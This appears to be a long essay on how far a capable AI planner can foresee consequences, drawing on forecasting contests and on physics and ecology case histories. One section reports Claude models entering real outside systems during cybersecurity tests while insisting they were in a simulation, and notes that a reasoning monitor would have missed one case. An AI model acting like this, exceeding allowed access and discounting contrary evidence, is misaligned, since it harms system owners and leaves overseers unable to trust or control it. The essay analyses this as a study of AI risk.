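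Those models are small, and developers have replaced GPT-4 several times, so these figures don't show how reliable the confidence of today's strongest models is on unfamiliar questions. An average over a whole test wouldn't show this either, because a model could be well calibrated overall and badly overconfident on the few questions unlike its training, as with the courier's island.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

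A planner can also misjudge what kind of situation it is in. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic had described three of the cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models had simply mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the systems were part of the exercise, despite considerable evidence that they weren't.

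Trusting the instructions was reasonable at first. But if a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then finds three independent clues, each ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, the odds should fall to even. Claude Mythos 5 met many such clues and kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to other copies of the model, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could recognise the evidence but discounted it while pursuing the task.

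Another model, used for internal research, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later corrected this mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on.

A second observer did not reliably help. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

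Four incidents are too few to establish how common such misjudgments are. Anthropic also attributes the incidents partly to recklessness, which concerns how much risk an agent accepts. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case, newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the setting was simulated. That statement was true in the recreation, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models would recognise the real world.

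### Three abilities behind a useful doubt

Researchers have measured the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs more than any other. It can prevent a disaster even when the predictor doesn't understand the new conditions. If every recorded marble stayed to the right of the ridge, a detector can flag one released on the left without knowing which law applies there.

Noticing that a model lacks a mechanism is harder, because every input may look ordinary. The homeowner who seals every draught sees normal room temperatures and a lower heating bill while damp builds up unmeasured. A detector trained on temperatures and bills would find nothing unusual. Small errors that always go in the same direction can reveal a missing mechanism, as they did with Mercury's orbit, but only if the mechanism already affects the data. Comparing rival models can also reveal one, but only if the right model is among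 them. None of the detection tests with images or text measured the ability to notice a missing mechanism.

Acting on the doubt is a separate problem, as the Claude incidents illustrate, and it can mean investigating many false alarms. Suppose a planner reviews 10,000 plans, ten of which would take it into unfamiliar conditions. Its detector flags 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The planner receives about 500 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so it has good reason to doubt any single alarm. A very capable planner might be able to investigate them all, for instance by simulating each plan in detail. But if the danger comes from a mechanism missing from the planner's model, a simulation built on that model would omit it too, and the planner would need a real-world trial.

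## Forecasting studies: how far human affairs can be predicted

Physicists have equations for the motion of air or a falling apple, but nobody has such equations for a family, an election or a market. Researchers instead measure how predictable these are by holding contests in which many forecasters answer the same questions. If forecasters using very different methods all reach about the same accuracy, their methods are probably not what limits them. Better data might still improve their forecasts, so a contest can show the limit for one task and one set of data, but not an absolute limit.

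### Six outcomes in the lives of 4,242 families

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the study had produced 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

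The contest had 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They predicted six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families to learn from, and scored their predictions for the rest with

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

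A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average. A simple formula did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. Its four variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

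The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams made large errors on the same few families, mostly those with unusual outcomes. The low scores show that the teams could hardly tell in advance which families would, for example, lose their homes. The large errors alone would not show this, since good forecasts can also have large errors on rare events, as with record-breaking heat.

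### Where the error comes from

Ian Lundberg and co-authors then interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divided the error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error arises when an algorithm picks up the wrong pattern. This was a serious risk in the Challenge, which had about six times as many variables as families with known outcomes. Data on more families would reduce learning error. Irreducible error remains even if the algorithm learns everything the data contain. In Nautilus, Lundberg gave the example of a parent dying during the child's teenage years, which no method could have predicted from a factor such as income.

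*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that the word "irreducible" can mislead, because an outcome is only ever unpredictable relative to particular information. If a child does well because a grandmother next door helps with homework, one more survey question would have made that success easier to predict. But no survey at age nine could have recorded a car accident at age thirteen, although a predictor could still estimate the chance of one.

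Richer data have improved predictions of some outcomes. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and co-authors published life2vec, a transformer trained on Danish records of work, income and health for millions of people. It predicted which adults would die within the next four years better than earlier methods. Predicting death in middle age is a different problem from predicting a teenager's grades, so this result does not show how far anyone could raise the scores in the Challenge.

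### The same songs and different hits

Some outcomes would stay uncertain even with a complete survey of everyone involved. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment, known as Music Lab, in which the same songs could gain popularity separately in several groups. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. Visitors in eight of the groups saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song, while those in the ninth chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with more than 14,000 visitors in all.

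The eight groups started with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of audience, but they produced different hits. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one group and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When the researchers listed the songs by popularity, earlier visitors had more influence and the results became harder to predict.

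A simple model called Pólya's urn shows how early chance can have lasting effects. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The best forecast is 50%, with a typical error of 29 percentage points. If eight of the first ten draws are red, the urn then holds nine red balls and three blue, and the best forecast becomes 75%, with a typical error of 12 points.

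An observer who knows the urn's rule can't improve on these figures. A forecaster who must name next year's hit song before anyone has heard it faces the same limit, because the result depends on early choices that nobody has made yet. Laplace's demon could work out those choices from the positions of atoms, but a real predictor can't measure people that finely. It can give sensible odds and update them as the first downloads come in. A planner that releases a product or a rumour can also watch the first results and adjust, if the release can still be reversed by then.

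### Experts and the five-year horizon

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable forecasts from political and economic experts in the 1980s. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock concluded in his 2005 book that specialists were barely more accurate than random guessing. Their accuracy also fell as they forecast further ahead, and Tetlock later wrote that it declined towards chance at about five years.

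People can forecast better over shorter periods. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence agency ran a tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about events less than a year away. Tetlock's team won, and he called its best members superforecasters. Such tournaments leave out questions with obvious answers, such as whether France will still exist next month, so a score near chance doesn't mean that human affairs are mostly random.

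### AI forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are calculated as 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average Brier score. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 50. In October 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for the general public and just over 61 for ordinary language models.

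Half of the questions on ForecastBench are drawn from databases, for example whether a share price will rise by a certain date. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May 2026. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on this second half.

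The human scores are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also says that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Forecasters on ForecastBench also see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score about 70.9 on these questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries tested did significantly worse than the price. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so much of their apparent foresight came from the people who had set the price. A planner usually has no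 such price for a private plan.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters who answer the same questions at the same time. In the table, zero means that a team of the best AI systems did as well as the professional team, and a negative number means that it did worse.

| Type of question | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
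| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The AI team gained most on multiple-choice and numerical questions, and took the lead only on numerical ones. These results are rough, because the 2026 contest had just 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the overall gap was 0.26 points by summer 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

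The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the main advantage of AI is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. People often have to rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can look up how often similar events have happened. That would explain why AI caught up first on questions drawn from databases.

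These results are good evidence that AI can match the best human forecasters over weeks and months, but they provide little evidence about the longer periods over which Tetlock's experts failed. The questions in the spring Metaculus contest all resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest periods.

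### What will happen, and what would happen if

A planner needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if it took a given action, but most contest questions ask only what will happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

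A correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose that towns flood in 2% of ordinary weeks and in 30% of weeks in which they order sandbags. "If the town orders sandbags, a flood is more likely" is a good forecast because towns order sandbags when the river is rising, but it is not a reason to avoid ordering them. The planner needs a causal forecast, which compares ordering with not ordering under the same river conditions.

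An AI system could produce one by making separate forecasts for thousands of combinations of circumstances, too many for a human team. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. We can't observe what would have happened in the real world if a decision had been different, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times.

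### A technology that moved faster than forecasters expected

Skilled forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, as they were about recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

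The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026, with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

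Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most tests, including FrontierMath, where it was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Todd says most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

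AI forecasters made similar errors. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These forecasts all depend on the pace of one technology, so a wrong assumption about that pace makes them fail together. A good average score across unrelated questions can hide such an error. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

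A forecast of 5% now looks much too low, but it was still fifty times the 0.1% at which the cautious planner in the earlier example would reject a plan. The forecasters had considered the event but misjudged how soon it would come. How society responds to a technology may be harder to foresee than the technology itself. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known AI scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

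### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast is reflexive if it changes its own outcome, as the bank's predictions of loan defaults did in the earlier example. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used the example of a run on a bank. Suppose that a bank has 1,000 depositors with equal savings, and enough cash to repay 300 of them this week. A forecaster whom everyone trusts announces the chance that the bank will fail:

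- If the forecaster announces 1%, only 50 depositors withdraw their money, and the bank survives.
- If the forecaster announces 99%, 600 depositors try to withdraw, and the bank fails.

Both forecasts would prove accurate, so a record of accuracy can't show which one the forecaster should have made. More data about the bank's loans wouldn't show this either, because the announcement itself determines the outcome. Keeping the forecast secret helps only partly. If the forecaster is also the bank's largest customer and quietly moves its own money, other depositors may notice and follow.

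A powerful agent might not have to predict the depositors if it can steer them. It could guarantee their savings, for instance, which would remove their reason to join a bank run. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to "make them be there". Steering people is like controlling an unstable system instead of forecasting it, and this option weakens any argument that a capable planner must fail because people are unpredictable.

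Salganik and Watts tested a form of steering in a later Music Lab experiment, published in 2008. They let download counts build up, then showed new visitors a false ranking in which the least popular songs appeared as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs gradually recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall than in groups that saw the true ranking. Someone who wanted only to promote particular songs would have partly succeeded, but would have missed the drop in total downloads unless they measured it.

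## Case histories: physical effects that experts left out of their models

Disasters caused by an overlooked physical effect are too rare and varied to study through contests like those between superforecasters and AI systems, which need many similar questions with known answers. The evidence therefore comes from case histories, which can show how a surprise came about but not how common such surprises are. The accepted explanation of a famous failure can also be wrong, as it seems to be in the best-known case.

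### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Scientists at Los Alamos, which supplied the device, had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen (deuterium). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron. A neutron that hits lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. Slow neutrons don't split lithium-7, and in the usual account the designers treated it as inert. But a fast neutron can split it:

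lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + slower neutron

This reaction makes tritium and leaves a neutron that can split lithium-6. Many accounts, including Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, attribute the miscalculation to an unexpected contribution from the fuel.

Bates and Chadwick (2024) write in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that physicists knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 to expect the reaction. The first published observation appeared on the day of the test. Its estimated rate was about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one way the reaction can happen. By July, a Los Alamos physicist had used mostly existing data to get within 8% of the modern value. A superhuman predictor could probably have done the same before the test.

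However, Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say that the usual account is false. Their laboratory's modern simulations show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood. Their paper doesn't include the simulations, so outsiders can't check them, but the agreement between two laboratories is good evidence. If they are right, the original model did leave out the lithium-7 reactions, but people were wrong for decades to think that this omission caused the error in the predicted yield.

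The yield was also less of a surprise than most accounts suggest. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes a message, sent eleven days before the test, in which the designers gave an upper limit that allowed for a yield this large. The designers did not expect such a yield but wanted safety planners to prepare for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test site, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. This preparation was useful even though the planners did not know what could make the yield so high.

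Their forecast of the fallout was much worse. Radioactive debris reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even if Bravo had produced only its expected yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on yield. A 7-megaton test in April produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. Before each test, planners marked out a sector where harmful fallout might land and made sure that nobody lived there, but this sector started only 15 miles wide. The wind was about ten degrees off the forecast, a normal error that happened to be in the wrong direction. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for institutions involved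 in nuclear weapons, so they had some reason to defend the planners. But every later test in the series at Bikini also contaminated Rongelap, which supports their view that Bravo's high yield was not the main cause.

### Starfish Prime and the pulse

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, more than 1,400 km away, about 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms rang and a telephone company's microwave link failed. The cause was an electromagnetic pulse, a very short and powerful burst of radio waves.

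Physicists had expected nuclear explosions at high altitude to produce a much weaker electromagnetic pulse than they did. In 1957 Hans Bethe estimated the pulse by extrapolating from explosions low in the atmosphere. According to the engineer Jerry Emanuelson, in *EMP History*, Bethe's estimate was more than a thousand times too small. A small test from a balloon in April 1958 gave the first warning. Its pulse began in the opposite direction to the one expected, had much higher frequencies, and was polarised horizontally instead of vertically. Scientists largely ignored these measurements until 1962 because they did not fit the theory.

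Conrad Longmire, a Los Alamos physicist, worked out the mechanism in 1963 after seeing recordings from two later tests. In outline, as explained by Longmire (1986), in *Justification and Verification of High-Altitude EMP Theory*:

1. The bomb emits gamma rays, most of which first hit air atoms at a height of about 30 km.
2. The gamma rays knock electrons out of these atoms, mostly forwards and at over 90% of the speed of light.
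3. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which creates a sideways electric current.
4. This current emits radio waves. The electrons almost keep up with the gamma rays, so the waves from the whole layer of air combine into one sharp pulse.

The third step explains why the extrapolation failed. At a height of 30 km, an electron travels about 170 metres before it stops, on a curve with a radius of about 85 metres, so its direction changes a lot. Near the ground, dense air stops it within a few metres, before its path can bend much. The magnetic field therefore made almost no difference in the explosions from which Bethe extrapolated.

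Every step relies on physics that was already well known in 1957. Longmire describes the theory as basically simple, and physicists who doubted it generally accepted it after doing the calculation their own way. This case strongly supports optimism about superhuman foresight, because a better reasoner could probably have predicted the pulse without new data.

### Starfish Prime and the radiation belt

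The explosion also filled part of near-Earth space with fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Nicholas Christofilos had suggested in 1957 that this could happen, and three small explosions in space, the Argus tests, had confirmed it in 1958. But the new belt was unexpectedly strong and persistent, according to Hoerlin's *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (1976). A tenth of the trapped electrons were still there after a year. Hoerlin counts three damaged satellites, while the American Physical Society (APS) reports damage to at least a third of the 24 then in orbit.

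Conflicting press reports make it hard to establish what experts had predicted. Time magazine reported that James Van Allen, who discovered the natural radiation belts, and other US scientists had expected any added radiation to disappear within days. But The Harvard Crimson's *Brief Danger* quotes a Time article in which Van Allen had predicted a belt of dangerous radiation. Press Association's *Two Weeks Before Bomb Effect Known* reported that just after the test, some scientists still doubted it had measurably affected the natural belt.

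Earlier tests gave conflicting evidence about what share of its electrons Starfish Prime would trap. By Hoerlin's figures, the Argus explosions had trapped between 2% and 27% of theirs, depending on the estimate. Starfish Prime was roughly a thousand times as powerful, so a forecaster who assumed a similar percentage would have expected a very strong radiation belt. But a bomb much larger than the Argus ones, exploded at a height of 77 km in 1958, had trapped only about one electron in ten million. Starfish Prime trapped about 5%, probably because jets of debris carried electrons across the magnetic field lines to great heights.

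A predictor that could not calculate these jets would have had to judge which earlier test was the better guide. The Argus bombs had also exploded hundreds of kilometres up, so a careful forecaster should have assigned a substantial probability to a strong radiation belt. That probability would have justified moving the test to a lower altitude, as the government did with later tests after this one damaged satellites.

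### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later, in a wind of about 68 km/h. Its main span was 853 metres long but only 12 metres wide, with shallow solid girders along the sides. The designer, Leon Moisseiff, had used an advanced theory of how cables and deck share a load. A federal inquiry found that the bridge could safely carry all the static forces that engineers normally considered, including a steady wind much stronger than the one that destroyed it.

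The static calculations left out the effect of the deck's own movement on the wind. When the deck twisted, the air pushed on it differently, and this push could add to the twisting. Let θ be the angle of twist, with θ′ its rate of change and θ″ its acceleration. A simplified equation for the motion is

θ″ + (*c* − *a*)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here ω sets the natural rhythm of the twisting, *c* is the friction that damps it, and *a* is the push from the air, which depends on the wind speed. If *a* is smaller than *c*, any twist dies away. If *a* is larger, each twist is bigger than the last. If each twist is 5% bigger and takes five seconds, the motion doubles in size about every 70 seconds. A static calculation assumes a motionless deck, so θ′ is zero and *a* disappears from the equation, which means the calculation could not have shown the danger, however precise it was.

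Engineers call this instability flutter. Many textbooks instead give a plausible but mistaken explanation, as also happened with Castle Bravo. In this explanation, swirls of air happened to form in time with the bridge's natural rhythm. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan showed in 1991 that this can't be right, because the swirls would have formed about once a second, while the deck twisted once every five seconds.

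Aircraft engineers had known about flutter since the First World War and had a mathematical theory of it by 1935. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. A predictor that knew both fields could have recognised the danger to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge during its design. Predicting the wind speed at which flutter starts is harder, because it depends on the exact shape of the deck, and engineers still use models in wind tunnels to measure it. Frederick Farquharson was testing such a model in 1940 because the deck had been heaving up and down since construction. He proposed changes to the girders days before the bridge collapsed, too late for anyone to make them.

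### Hazards that experts checked in advance

Experts have also investigated catastrophic effects before they could happen. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Physicists soon concluded that this was very unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602.

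Burning air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses energy when its hot electrons give off radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Both rates increase with the square of the air's density, so the ratio between them depends only on temperature. The physicists called this ratio the safety factor:

*S* = (rate of energy loss) / (rate of energy gain)

*S* stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature of roughly 100 billion degrees.

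That margin was probably wider than it looks beside Bravo, whose yield was more than twice the prediction, because the physicists had deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than seemed likely. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would also have taken a much larger bomb than any they were considering, and another process would have drained still more energy from such a large fireball. An error in any one of these steps would probably not have reversed the conclusion. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. The risk therefore still included the chance that the argument itself was flawed.

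The safety reviews of particle colliders relied less on calculation and more on natural experiments. CERN's 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider estimated that cosmic rays had already caused as many comparable collisions on Earth as about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole research programme. This argument covers even dangers nobody has thought of because it depends on the observed outcome of those collisions, whereas LA-602 could rule out only the reactions it analysed.

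However, natural experiments rarely match artificial ones exactly. Anything a cosmic ray creates usually passes through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, whereas a collider's head-on collisions could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. The reviewers therefore had to add an argument based on very dense stars, which would stop even fast particles.

Both checks began when someone named the danger. That danger was the end of the world, which attracts more attention than a bridge design does.

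### Which errors better reasoning would have prevented

| Surprise | Kind of error | What could have revealed it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo's yield | Unknown, perhaps a wrong parameter | The designers' own upper limit allowed for it |
| Bravo's fallout | A wrong parameter, the width of the cloud | The cloud from a 10-megaton test in 1952 |
| Starfish Prime's pulse | An omitted process | Known physics, and the balloon test of 1958 |
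| Starfish Prime's belt | A wrong parameter, and probably an omitted process | The Argus tests |
| Collapse at Tacoma Narrows | An omitted process | Aircraft engineers' theory of flutter |

None of these cases is known to have resulted from an arithmetic error. A superhuman predictor would very probably have predicted the pulse and the flutter, and it would probably have assigned a high enough probability to the wide fallout and the strong belt to change the plans. Nobody can say whether it would have predicted Bravo's yield correctly, because the cause is still unknown.

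None of the explained cases required undiscovered physics, unlike the error in Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. This is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because the cases are a biased sample. Writers more often retell failures that experts later explained with familiar physics, since these make better stories than failures that were never explained.

### Solving a stated problem and finding the right one

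AI systems are already extremely good at physics once someone has stated the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

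Two weaker systems made an error like Bethe's on a problem about four-dimensional spacetime. The most relevant published paper dealt with five dimensions, and they used its formulas unchanged even though the formulas didn't apply. Astra adapted them correctly, so more capable systems may be better at noticing when a formula doesn't apply. But the problem specified the number of dimensions, whereas a physicist asked how strong a high-altitude pulse would be has to think of the Earth's magnetic field without being prompted.

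Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a given curve to an equation that would produce it, somewhat as Longmire had to work backwards from the recorded pulses to a mechanism. No system solved it. This is only slight evidence of a general weakness, because it was a single problem and the intended solution stretched the meaning of the question.

Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in the research, after choosing a theory and deciding what question to answer with it. In their experience, AI systems are worse at these earlier steps and often propose problems about uninteresting details. They did not measure this, and they accept that other researchers may have a different impression. At Tacoma Narrows, engineers set out to determine whether the deck could carry a given load, when it would have been more useful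 to ask what else the wind could do to it.

Cheap calculation could partly make up for poor judgment about which effects to check. At $3 per check, testing a plan against a list of 10,000 known physical effects would cost $30,000, and the list would surely include flutter. But the pulse came from a combination of gamma rays, thin air and a magnetic field. The list contains about 50 million pairs of effects, which would cost $150 million to check, and about 170 billion groups of three. Even a planner with almost perfect knowledge of physics would have to judge which combinations were worth calculating.

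## Case histories: ecological interventions with unforeseen chains of effects

Choosing which combinations of effects to calculate is even harder in an ecosystem than in physics. Species eat each other, compete for food and give each other shelter, so adding or removing one also changes the numbers of others it never meets. Ecologists call an effect indirect if it passes through at least one other species. An indirect effect can be stronger than the direct effect and work in the opposite direction.

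### A lake with three kinds of fish

Suppose a lake contains pike, perch and minnows. Pike eat both of the others, and perch eat minnows. An angling club wants more minnows and plans to remove all 20 pike. In the long run, the numbers follow two simple rules:

perch = 500 − 10 × pike

minnows = 20,000 − 100 × pike − *q* × perch

Each perch lowers the minnow population by *q*. Removing one pike directly adds 100 minnows. It also adds 10 perch, which lower the minnow population by 10*q*, so the net gain is 100 − 10*q* minnows. Minnows multiply within a summer, but perch take several years to do so.

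| *q* | Minnows with 20 pike | One summer after removal (still 300 perch) | Long run (500 perch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16,500 | 18,500 | 17,500 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 17,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

The plan works if *q* is 5 but leaves fewer minnows if *q* is 20. If the club knows only that *q* is between 3 and 30, it can't tell whether it will end up with more minnows or fewer. A one-summer trial would mislead the club, because the number of minnows rises by 2,000 at first whatever *q* is.

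If ten species all affect one another, an effect can travel from any one of them to any other by 109,601 different routes, even counting only routes that visit no species twice. Real food webs have a smaller share of the possible links, but many have far more than ten species.

### How much data would settle the direction

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis modeled what happens to whole ecosystems when people keep adding or removing one species. He assumed that ecologists know the strength of each direct interaction to within a factor of ten. Often he could not determine from the models whether a species would increase or decrease in the long run, or which interactions would matter most. He also warned that short-term observations are no use for estimating long-term effects.

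In 2011, Mark Novak and co-authors examined how accurate ecologists' data would have to be to make useful predictions. Ecologists needed very good measurements even with only about 25 interactions between species. Rough estimates were still better than knowing only which interactions help a species and which harm it.

Eric Berlow and co-authors got a more encouraging result in 2009, when they removed species one at a time from 600 simulated food webs. They could predict the effect on another species well from the total mass of each species and the body size of the one removed. On average, predictions were better in larger food webs. The simulations assumed that body size helped determine how fast animals ate, but the method also worked on field data where feeding was the main interaction. A superhuman predictor might find more such shortcuts.

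Even if the direction of an effect is uncertain, a planner can estimate the odds. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, recommend working out every value an interaction could take and how likely each is. In 1998, Yodzis took a similar approach to a proposed cull of fur seals off southern Africa, which supporters hoped would leave more hake for fishing boats. He found that a cull was more likely to reduce the total catch of commercial fish than to increase it.

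### Flathead Lake

In 1949 fishery managers put opossum shrimp into Kootenay Lake in British Columbia to feed rainbow trout. The shrimp instead helped kokanee, a landlocked salmon, grow much faster and larger. Managers then stocked the shrimp in more than 100 other lakes, mainly to feed kokanee.

*Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* (Spencer, McClelland and Stanford, 1991) describes the effects of shrimp stocking on Flathead Lake in Montana. The state wildlife agency put shrimp into three lakes upstream between 1968 and 1975, and by 1981 the shrimp had drifted down into Flathead. Many of the lake's kokanee salmon spawned in McDonald Creek, where they attracted eagles, bears and tourists.

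| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Peak count of spawning kokanee in the creek | 26,000–118,000 (1979–1985) | 330 in 1987, 50 in 1989 |
| Kokanee caught by anglers in a year | Often more than 100,000 | Under 6,000 in 1987, none reported in 1988 or 1989 |
| Peak count of bald eagles at the creek | 639 in 1981 | 25 in 1989 |
| Visits to the viewing area | 46,500 in 1983 | Fewer than 1,000 in 1989 |

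The planners had overlooked the shrimp's daily migration. Opossum shrimp spend the day near the bottom, more than 30 metres down, and swim up at night to eat zooplankton. Kokanee feed mostly by day in the top 30 metres, so they seldom met the shrimp. Both ate the same food, and water fleas, the kokanee's main food, fell from 2.8 per litre to 0.35. In Kootenay Lake, unusual currents had carried the shrimp into a shallow bay, where they had no deep water to hide in.

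The shrimp also fed young lake trout, which grow up to eat kokanee. The shrimp were very probably the main cause of the kokanee's collapse, because the population had survived for decades despite dams that had damaged some spawning grounds and anglers who often took half or more of the adults in a year.

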